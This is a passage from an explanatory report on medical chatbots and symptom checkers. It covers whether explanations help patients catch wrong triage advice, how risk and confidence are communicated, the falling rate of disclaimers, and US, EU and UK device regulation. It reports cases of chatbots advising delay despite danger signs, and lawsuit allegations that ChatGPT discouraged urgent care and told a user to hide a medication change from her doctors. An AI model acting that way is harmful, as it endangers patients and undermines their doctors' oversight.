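1. The reasons are faithful to what produced the advice.
2. The patient can judge whether they are good reasons.
3. The patient takes the trouble to do so.

Weaknesses in the premises compound. If, to use invented numbers, the reasons reveal the mistake in 80% of wrong results, half of patients read them properly, and half of those can recognise it, patients would catch only 20% of wrong results.

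#### Are the reasons faithful?

A defender of explanations could reply that it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. If a chatbot writes that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care because it may come from a bleed, that argument is medically sound however the model arrived at it. A patient can look up the claim without knowing anything about the model.

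This reply works only for what the explanation contains. If the reasons don't mention a patient's blood thinners, the patient can't tell whether the model took them into account and they made little difference, or whether it ignored them. An unfaithful explanation is also a poor guide to what to correct. A patient who is told that the advice depended on a fever may take their temperature again when the advice actually depended on something else.

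#### Can patients judge them?

Medical reasoning is hard for people without medical training to judge, and they tend to judge it by whether they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to flawed reasoning in model answers, found that agreement with the answer was the main influence on trust, even when the reasoning contained errors. Participants were also poor at noticing missing steps. A patient who already believes that their chest pain is heartburn may therefore accept almost any explanation that reaches the same conclusion.

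People with relevant knowledge are better at judging a chatbot's advice when the case is clear. Wadhwa and colleagues found that, in unambiguous cases, the odds of Indian community health workers trusting a chatbot's advice were 3.9 times as high when the advice was right as when it was wrong. Most patients don't have that training, and many of the cases they bring to a chatbot are ambiguous.

The best reply to the objection is that patients know things about themselves that the tool doesn't. Someone who can't judge whether fever and neck stiffness suggest meningitis can easily notice that an explanation lists "no fever" when they have one. Reasons that state facts about the patient are therefore more useful for catching mistakes than general medical statements. A patient can confirm or deny "your temperature is normal and your neck moves freely" but can't check "your symptoms are consistent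 with a viral infection."

An experiment with quiz players gives this idea some support. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had 23 experienced players answer questions as teams, see suggestions from two AI systems and then choose a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The players also tended to trust superficial features, such as quotations, that were not the best predictors of whether an AI system was right. Patients might benefit less, because the players were experts at their task, but patients can also check the facts of their own case more easily than a quiz clue.

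Checking the facts a tool used catches only some of its mistakes. If the facts are all correct but the conclusion is wrong, listing those facts may only reassure the patient.

#### Do patients take the trouble?

The low click rates on sources suggest that many people don't check them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that the value of an explanation depends on the effort needed to check it. If opening and reading a guideline takes ten minutes, few people with a sore throat will do it, and someone in severe pain may be unable to.

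*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) gives a reason for more optimism. In a chat, users can quickly check a fact against an outside source, regenerate the answer or ask for the reasoning, which older decision tools rarely allowed. Most of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they checked answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources.

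Some of these quick checks are better than others. Asking the same chatbot to justify its answer may only produce a better-written defence of the same mistake. Asking the question again can show that the advice changes, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Comparing one important claim with a health service's website takes little longer and gives the patient independent evidence.

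Developers can also reduce the effort by putting the deciding facts next to the advice, such as "See a doctor today because you have a fever and pain in your side." A patient who has no pain in the side would notice the mistake without opening anything. None of these experiments gave patients a mixture of right and wrong triage advice with and without such a sentence, so how many mistakes patients would catch this way is unknown.

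### When the text names a danger sign but advises waiting

Sometimes an explanation contains the evidence that the advice is wrong, and this is when it should be most likely to expose the mistake. In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but still usually recommended care within 24–48 hours.

Kim and colleagues' results offer the closest test of how people respond to explanations that contradict themselves. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations did so. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still followed these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions probably helped people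 reject wrong answers, but they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

Anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million, but the asthma patient would have to know what raised carbon dioxide means during an attack to see the problem in the chatbot's answer. Most people would learn little from "an early sign of poor ventilation", and the reassuring remark about speaking in full sentences is much easier to understand. If the chatbot had written "this can mean that your breathing is starting to fail", many more readers would have seen the conflict with a two-day wait.

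A chatbot can mention a danger without contradicting its advice. It may reasonably say that a sudden headache can mean a bleed in the brain, but that this patient's headache came on slowly over several days, after a cold. If it says instead that the headache came on suddenly, that this can mean a bleed, and that the patient should rest until Friday, the advice contradicts the warning. The patient should then act on the danger sign and get emergency care.

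Patients shouldn't have to find such conflicts themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect inconsistencies and highlight them. Correcting triage advice before the patient sees it would be safer. A second program could list the danger signs that the answer attributes to the patient, look up the level of care each one requires and block any answer that recommends a lower level. This would catch the answer that described a sudden headache but advised rest, but not the error in the GPT-4o conversation where the user never mentioned the sudden onset, because the chatbot's answer didn't mention it either.

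## Telling patients how sure the tool is

A patient who understands the reasons for a result still has to decide how seriously to take it. Symptom checkers often use phrases such as "this is probably nothing serious", which could refer to the chance of a dangerous condition, the tool's certainty about its answer, or how long the patient can safely wait. A patient may feel reassured about all three when the result justifies reassurance about only one.

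### Likelihood, confidence and urgency

The likelihood of a condition is the share of people with the same symptoms who have it. Confidence is how strongly the tool's information supports that figure, and urgency is how soon the person needs care. Urgency doesn't follow from likelihood, so a clot in the lung can be unlikely and still need attention the same night.

A tool's confidence is easy to overlook because the same percentage can rest on very different information. Suppose a tool gives an older person with a new headache a 1% chance of temporal arteritis, an artery inflammation that can cause blindness. If the person has already answered questions about their scalp, jaw and eyesight, further questions will hardly change the figure. But if they have typed only "headache", a single answer could change it a lot. For example, if jaw pain on chewing is four times as common in people with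 arteritis as in people without it, reporting that pain raises the chance from 1% to about 4%. When confidence is low, the tool should usually ask another question or recommend an examination before reassuring the person.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people use words such as "likely" both for the chance of an event and for how well founded a theory is. A patient who reads "likely migraine" can't tell which meaning applies.

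Researchers who study language models usually use "confidence" to mean the probability a model gives to its answer being right. If the answer is "migraine", its confidence is the same as the probability it gives to migraine. So a patient who reads "I'm 70% confident that this is migraine" still doesn't know how much information the 70% is based on, or what might make up the other 30%.

### Why an unlikely condition can need urgent care

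The rule for how cautious a tool should be also works for one patient and one disease. If C is the cost of a needless visit and B the benefit of prompt care when the disease is present, a patient whose chance of the disease is p should see a doctor when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

For example, a 68-year-old with a new headache, a tender scalp and jaw pain on chewing might have a 4% chance of temporal arteritis. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a real patient with these symptoms may well have a higher chance. A 4% chance is above the threshold for prompt care, so the patient should get it even though arteritis is unlikely.

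If 100 such patients see a doctor, 96 of them don't have arteritis, and their visits cost 96 times C. The other four each gain 50 times C, or 200 times C in total, so the group has a net gain of 104 times C. Some of the 96 may have another problem that needs treatment.

The conclusion doesn't depend on B being exactly 50 times C. At a 4% chance, prompt care is worthwhile if B is more than 24 times C (96 ÷ 4). Most people would accept far more than 24 needless visits to keep their sight, but B is smaller than the full value of their sight because some people with arteritis would keep it even if they waited. If one in five of them would lose their sight by waiting, and prompt care would save it, keeping one's sight would have to be worth more than 120 needless visits for prompt care to be worthwhile.

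The cost of a visit also varies between patients. If C were five times as high for someone without insurance, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and the formula would favor waiting even though the danger to their eyes was the same. A cheaper first step, such as a free call to a nurse, would lower both C and the threshold. A tool that includes cheap ways to get care can therefore give poorer patients better advice.

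The most likely cause of this patient's headache may still be migraine or tension. A result that gives only "probably a tension headache" could be true and still lead to the patient losing their sight, so the tool has to state the urgency separately.

### Words and numbers

In conversation, people most often express likelihood in words, but they understand those words very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that average interpretations of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European medicine labels, "common" officially means 1% to 10%.

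People also tend to overestimate small risks that are described in words, as Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) found in *Words or numbers?*, a review of ten randomised trials on the side effects of drugs. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%.

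*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people estimated risks more accurately from words and numbers together than from words alone. It advises against using words alone, especially for risks adjusted to the individual patient, which is the kind a symptom checker gives. In 10 of the 12 samples asked about this in the review of verbal probabilities, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

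This research is mostly about side effects, so it may not fully apply to the conditions a symptom checker suggests. Someone deciding whether to take a drug may focus on a "rare" harm, while someone hoping to avoid a trip to hospital may take "unlikely" to mean they can stay at home. Even a patient given a number, such as "4%", needs to know that this chance is high enough to justify seeking care.

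The same probability can also seem larger or smaller depending on its format. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people respond to single probabilities. They found strong evidence that a chance seems larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate per 100, although several studies found no effect. Percentages and rates per 100 seemed about equally large. The arteritis patient might worry more about "1 in 25" than about "4%" or "4 out of 100 people".

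A developer could use "1 in 25" to persuade patients to seek care, but the format makes conditions harder to compare because a larger number means a smaller chance, as in "1 in 25" and "1 in 200". Writing "4 out of 100" and "0.5 out of 100" avoids this problem, though half a person is awkward. When both chances are small, counts out of 1,000 are easier to read, such as "8 out of 1,000" and "5 out of 1,000".

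Researchers disagree about whether "4 out of 100 people" is easier to understand than "4%". *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) calls the first format consistently easier, but *Evidence-based risk communication*, a systematic review, found the comparison inconclusive. Counts may help more with combining several probabilities, which is much harder than reading a single one, and this may explain part of the disagreement. *Beyond Fracture Probability* notes that even children can combine probabilities when they are given as counts of people. Both sources favour pictures, such as a grid of 100 small figures with four coloured in, which also shows the 96 people who don't have the disease.

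Whichever format a tool uses, it should say which group the number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design patient decision aids, recommends "10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%". For the headache patient, the group could be everyone with a headache, everyone aged 68 with a headache or everyone of that age with the same three symptoms, and the chance of arteritis differs greatly among these groups. "About 4 out of 100 people with your age and symptoms" states the group. It also uses "about" to show that the figure is approximate, because "3.87%" would suggest a precision that no symptom checker has.

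### The order of a list

A ranked list of conditions shows which is more likely but not by how much. The list "tension headache, migraine, temporal arteritis" could mean chances of 90%, 6% and 4%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. It also puts temporal arteritis, the only one of the three that needs urgent treatment, last, where a hurried reader may miss it.

Putting the worst condition first avoids that problem but can frighten people. In *The Presentation of Health-Related Search Results*, Lauckner and Hsieh (2013) asked 274 American students to imagine having four symptoms, including headaches and chest pain, and showed them a page of ten search results for each. Either three or seven of the results mentioned a serious illness, such as a brain tumour, and these were listed either first or last. The linked pages contained the same medical information in every version.

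Students rated the symptom as more severe when the serious results came first (4.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.66). They thought they were slightly more likely to have the illness when there were seven serious results instead of three (3.32, compared with 3.17). Students who gave higher ratings for severity or likelihood also felt more frightened.

The effects were small. Lauckner and Hsieh write that placement explained 12% of the variation in perceived severity, but all the factors in their statistical model together explained 2%. The students weren't ill, and they were looking at search results rather than a short list of conditions. Still, the finding fits the interviews about self-triage, in which a participant became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

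A tool could avoid the choice by showing two short lists, one of the most likely causes and one of less likely causes that a doctor should rule out soon. The headache patient would see tension headache and migraine in the first list and arteritis in the second. This layout would make clear that arteritis is listed because it is dangerous, though a long second list could frighten people.

### Hedging and the length of an answer

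Chatbots also convey certainty through the length and wording of their answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence in each answer, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

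The models in that study are now old, but the effect of length depends on how people read answers, and that hasn't changed. A chatbot that writes six paragraphs about a headache may seem more reliable than one that writes two, even if both have equally little information about the patient.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that a chatbot's tone made little difference. The 115 participants saw 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child, some in a confident tone and some in a tentative one. They mostly thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. Accuracy mattered much more, and participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower on a seven-point scale. But 41 of the 115 thought the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate.

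This survey is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, and accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check them. The results may differ because the hedging in the 2024 study followed the model's confidence in each answer, whereas in the survey it was only a style of writing. If a chatbot writes "I may be wrong" in every answer, the phrase can't help readers identify the wrong ones.

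### Is the stated confidence well calibrated?

Hedging can only guide a patient if the tool's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. Of the answers a chatbot gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. If only 140 out of 200 such answers are right, or 70%, the chatbot is overconfident.

A tool can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a patient decide which answers to follow. This happens if it is right in half of all cases and shows "50% sure" every time. A model can also rank cases perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every emergency a 60% chance of being an emergency and every other case a 50% chance.

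In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues found that current models are good at ranking written cases by how dangerous they are. This ranking ability doesn't show that, when a model estimates a 20% chance of an emergency, 20 out of 100 such patients have one.

The Boston clinic study gives more direct evidence from a slightly older model, AMIE, and its results are less encouraging. AMIE's confidence rose as much in conversations where its suggestions didn't improve as in those where they did. Patients therefore have no good reason yet to assume that a current chatbot's "90% sure" answers are right nine times out of ten.

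Researchers measure a model's confidence mainly by using the probabilities it calculates for each fragment of text or by asking it how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites research in which stated confidence was better calibrated. Asking the model is also often the only option for outsiders, who can't use methods that need access to the inner workings of commercial models like ChatGPT. The paper describes calibration for questions about medical images as still at an early stage, which matters for patients who send a chatbot a photograph of a rash.

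Developers could improve calibration by comparing the tool's stated confidence with confirmed diagnoses and correcting the figures. For example, if diagnoses given 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the tool could show "70%" instead. Developers would need to check the correction for each type of complaint, because a tool can be overconfident about headaches and underconfident about rashes and still look well calibrated on average. They would also need to redo the correction whenever the model changed.

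### How often chatbots show disclaimers

A medical disclaimer is a statement that the tool is not a doctor or can't replace one, whereas a referral is advice to see a professional. Studies that count only disclaimers get very different results from those that also count referrals.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. Across all years, disclaimers were more common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1%) than in answers about emergencies (4.8%).

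Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, also counted referrals, using four models and 227 real questions from patients who had not yet seen a doctor about the problem. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models, most of them newer, but only on mental health. The table gives their results for questions worded as if from a patient or caregiver.

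| Study | Models | Not-a-doctor disclaimer | Advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Four from 2025 | 0.97% | – |
| Reis and colleagues | Four, tested in July 2025 | – | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | 41, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 95% |

A few models account for much of the 14%, so it doesn't mean that disclaimers are coming back. When the question came from a patient, Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers and Grok 4.6 in 40%, compared with 2% for Claude Fable 5 and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the earlier study, answers to mental health questions also had more disclaimers than answers on most other topics.

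All three teams used the models through programming interfaces, so they did not count notices that companies show on the screen outside the model's answer. ChatGPT and Gemini still show a general notice there, such as "AI can make mistakes".

Referrals are so common that patients learn little from them. Reis and colleagues found that three of the four models usually recommended seeing a professional even when the question was not urgent. Urgent wording was more informative, since only 4% to 10% of urgent referrals went to patients with low-urgency problems. But GPT-4o used it so sparingly that, judging from its totals, at least 19 of the 40 most urgent questions got no urgent referral. Some of those patients may have needed only a prompt appointment.

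Disclaimers also don't reliably make people more careful. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that they did little to reduce trust when the advice seemed credible, and that where they were placed made no significant difference. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the effect of disclaimers on whether people would seek a second opinion varied between scenarios. Reis and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional. The fall in disclaimers from 26.3% to 0.97% may therefore matter less than its size suggests.

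### Warnings about language models in general

A longer and more specific warning might work better than a single line. Zhou and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the standard disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", below a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of language models and rated how important each risk was. Each card described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Everyone then saw the same five conversations on topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, with answers from GPT-5.2.

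The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The participants' comments suggest why. Many wrote that they would be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some also misunderstood the examples; one thought an example about privacy meant that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records.

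Greater confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought the trust and confidence of less knowledgeable people closer to those of better-informed people, which may be a benefit. People who already knew more were more confident with the cards than without them. However, the study tested knowledge with only two questions and measured confidence with one.

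The cards made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship. This pattern is sensible, but participants never had to accept or reject any advice, so the experiment can't show whether the cards led people to rely on chatbots more appropriately.

Lower trust could harm people who judge their symptoms less accurately than the tool does. A card warning that chatbots can invent facts doesn't help a 68-year-old with a headache judge whether the advice is wrong. A note that the advice doesn't yet take jaw pain into account would be more useful, because the patient can say straight away whether they have it.

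## Intended use and legal responsibility

A product's intended use is the purpose its maker declares for it. That declaration can change which laws apply to the product, even if a disclaimer doesn't change what patients do. Actual use is what people do with the product, and foreseeable use is what the maker could reasonably expect them to do with it.

OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT Health that the product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Its usage policies, as revised in October 2025, also bar people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Yet Pew found that many Americans use chatbots to look for the cause of their symptoms, which is very close to seeking a diagnosis.

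### Declared purpose or foreseeable use

The best argument for basing a product's legal status on its declared purpose is that nobody can test a product without knowing what it is for. A general chatbot writes poems, corrects spreadsheets and answers questions about rashes, and no single standard of accuracy fits all three. Makers also can't control how customers use their products. Some parents weigh a baby on kitchen scales, but that doesn't make the scales a medical device. If customers' behaviour decided a product's legal status, a company could not know in advance which rules it had to follow. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse all health questions, which would leave a person without a doctor worse off if the chatbot's answers were better than a guess.

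The weakness of this argument is that the maker writes the declaration and benefits from it. A company that openly sells a symptom checker takes on the duties of a device maker, while a company whose general chatbot gives the same answers may avoid those duties by denying any medical purpose.

One argument for basing legal responsibility on foreseeable use is that a patient's injury is the same whatever use the maker declared. AI companies have also actively supported medical use. OpenAI, for example, has physicians review example answers to health questions and lets users connect their medical records. A company that does this can hardly claim that its product is not intended for medical use.

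But foreseeable use alone is too broad a test, because people also foreseeably look up symptoms in encyclopaedias and search engines. A better test is what the maker has built and promoted the product to do, with the declaration as one piece of evidence. Under this test, a chatbot trained to ask how chest pain began and to recommend an ambulance would probably be a medical product, while a recipe chatbot that someone happens to ask about chest pain would not. Foreseeable use would still matter to the separate question of how much care the maker owes to people who use the product in ways the maker did not intend.

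US regulators can already consider more than what a maker says about its product. A federal regulation defines intended use as the maker's objective intent, which officials may infer from the maker's claims, the product's design and the way it is sold. Under a provision added in 2021, a maker does not intend a new use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. The provision doesn't mention members of the public who consult a chatbot that no regulator has authorised.

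### When patient software is a medical device in the United States

A product is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and revised on 29 January. The guidance, which is not legally binding, states that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

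For many low-risk software products, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means it does not intend to enforce the device rules even if they apply. It generally takes this approach to software that helps patients manage their own condition without suggesting specific treatments. Its examples include software that uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a health care provider. A simple symptom checker can therefore be a medical device and still reach the public without FDA review.

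| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Offers a clinician treatment options and meets all four criteria of the exclusion | Not a device |
| Offers a clinician the only appropriate option and otherwise meets the criteria | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Matches a patient's answers to a symptom checklist and advises when to see someone | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
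| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose | Device under FDA oversight |

A chatbot fits this scheme badly. It may begin with a list of common causes, like the checklist, and three messages later tell the same person to stop taking a medicine. The checklist in the example is also much more limited than a chatbot that can discuss any symptom, drug or test result.

The FDA's policy on wellness products, which it also updated in January 2026, gives makers another way to avoid device rules. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), both January updates follow the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation. The wellness policy covers low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle, such as an app that tracks sleep. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers to limit both design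 and marketing to wellness, and to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management. A chatbot could qualify if it comments on a user's step count, but not if it says the user's breathlessness may be a clot in the lung, because that concerns a disease.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the type behind chatbots. The paper proposes no rules. On its page for the paper, the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

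The paper suggests judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Risk rises when software moves from giving information to directing action, and rises again if it acts by itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can direct action without containing the word "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. "Crushing chest pain with sweating needs an ambulance" is phrased as a fact, but it is an instruction to anyone with those symptoms.

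The FDA also asks how to assess a conversation that begins by giving information and ends by giving instructions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering risk across realistic conversations, not just single answers. For tools that advise on the level of care, it is considering the harm of both under-triage and over-triage. Testing might combine benchmarks with confirmation under realistic conditions, for example with actors playing patients. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone, which is a strong reason to require testing under realistic conditions.

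The most important open question for symptom checkers is which generative AI functions count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify this. The law firm expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Chatbots change within months, so people will probably use several more generations of them before the FDA settles the question.

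### Why the exclusion stops at clinicians

To fall outside the device definition, decision-support software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them.

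An explanation could help a symptom checker meet the last criterion. The FDA recommends stating the software's purpose, the information it used, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unknown about the patient. A symptom checker could show patients all of this in plain language, but it would still fail the third criterion because its user is not a health care professional. It would therefore remain outside the exclusion unless Congress changed the law.

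The exclusion seems to be based on the idea that software is less dangerous when a competent person checks its advice before acting. A doctor can compare a recommendation with training, other patients and an examination, which patients mostly can't do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that patient-facing tools may need tighter controls because people with little medical knowledge are less able to recognise errors.

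Experiments on explanations support that concern. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, adding reasons to an answer made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. A woman with a suspected urinary infection can confirm that she has a fever, but she can't judge whether the developers tested the software on enough patients like her. Giving her the documentation that a doctor would receive might only make the advice look more authoritative.

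Clinicians do not reliably check the software either. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up their own correct answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. If the exclusion is based on the assumption that clinicians can spot the software's mistakes, this evidence is a reason to narrow it for clinicians rather than extend it to patients.

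Accountability is a stronger reason to treat the two groups differently. A doctor who follows bad software has a professional duty to the patient, a licence to lose and usually insurance. A patient who follows it without a doctor has none of these protections, so only the maker can be held responsible.

The FDA also does not consider the fourth criterion met when a decision is critical and time-sensitive, because even a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. In the FDA's example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems for a clinician to consider can be exempt from the device rules, but software that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours can't. Emergency triage advice would therefore fail the criterion even if a doctor were reading it. A patient at home, who may be frightened, in pain and alone, is probably even less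 able to review the reasons.

A limited extension would be easier to defend. If an app tells a woman that a published guideline recommends breast screening at her age, she knows her age, can read the guideline, and can take a week to check. The FDA already uses enforcement discretion for software that gives such recommendations from established authorities. To justify going further, a developer would need a trial showing that the explanation helped patients reject wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice.

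### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, as stated in labels, instructions, promotional material and the clinical evaluation. Software for general purposes is not a device, even when people use it in health care. A symptom checker sold for finding possible causes of symptoms normally is one, and its class depends mainly on what a wrong decision could cause:

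| Role of the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Most other medical software | I |

Makers can certify most class I software themselves, but an independent body must assess software in class IIa or above. Read literally, the rule could put any tool that might miss a heart attack in class III. Under official EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the software determines the decision, so a tool that only informs care in a critical situation can be class IIa. That gives makers a reason to describe their advice as information. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the rule for software.

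The maker of a medical device must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If laypeople will use the device, the maker must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that they misinterpret its results. These duties are sensible for a symptom checker, but they don't apply to a company whose chatbot isn't legally a medical device.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, human oversight and adequate accuracy. High-risk systems include medical devices that need independent assessment and systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare. The triage category clearly covers software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department. It is less certain whether it covers an app that tells someone at home to call an ambulance, because the passage on triage mostly concerns emergency calls and the dispatch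 of ambulances, police and firefighters.

The duties for listed uses such as emergency triage were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

### Rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation mainly when someone else uses an automated result to make a decision about them. Under the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation that used a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

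The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company might instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

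Neither right is much use to someone using a chatbot alone, because a user who stays in bed on ChatGPT's advice has made the decision themselves. This could be different at a German clinic that uses a Rheport score to choose which new patients to see first. If the score alone determined a patient's place in the queue, and the delay affected her significantly, she would have a good argument for an explanation. If a doctor genuinely weighed the score against her referral letter, the GDPR right would probably not apply.

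### The position in the United Kingdom

Whether software is a medical device in the UK also depends on its intended purpose. Great Britain's 2002 device regulations derive from older EU law, under which much standalone software is class I. The same symptom checker could therefore need an independent assessment in Germany but only the maker's own certification in England. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has proposed moving more software into higher classes. It does not accept a statement that a product is "not a medical device" if the maker claims medical uses elsewhere. UK data protection law gives people safeguards for significant automated decisions, including an explanation and human review, but these too apply to decisions that an organisation makes about someone.

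### The lawsuits of 2026

Courts may settle some of these questions before regulators do. Three American lawsuits from 2026 concern medical advice from ChatGPT. All three are too recent for a trial to have established whether their allegations are true.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who seek health advice. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment for a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). In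 the terms used to test symptom checkers, he alleges under-triage followed by over-reliance.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court on 27 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. According to the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), Wan cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that her parents also allege the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors. Wan died in February 2026. When EconoTimes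 reported the case on 28 October, no court had tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to her death.

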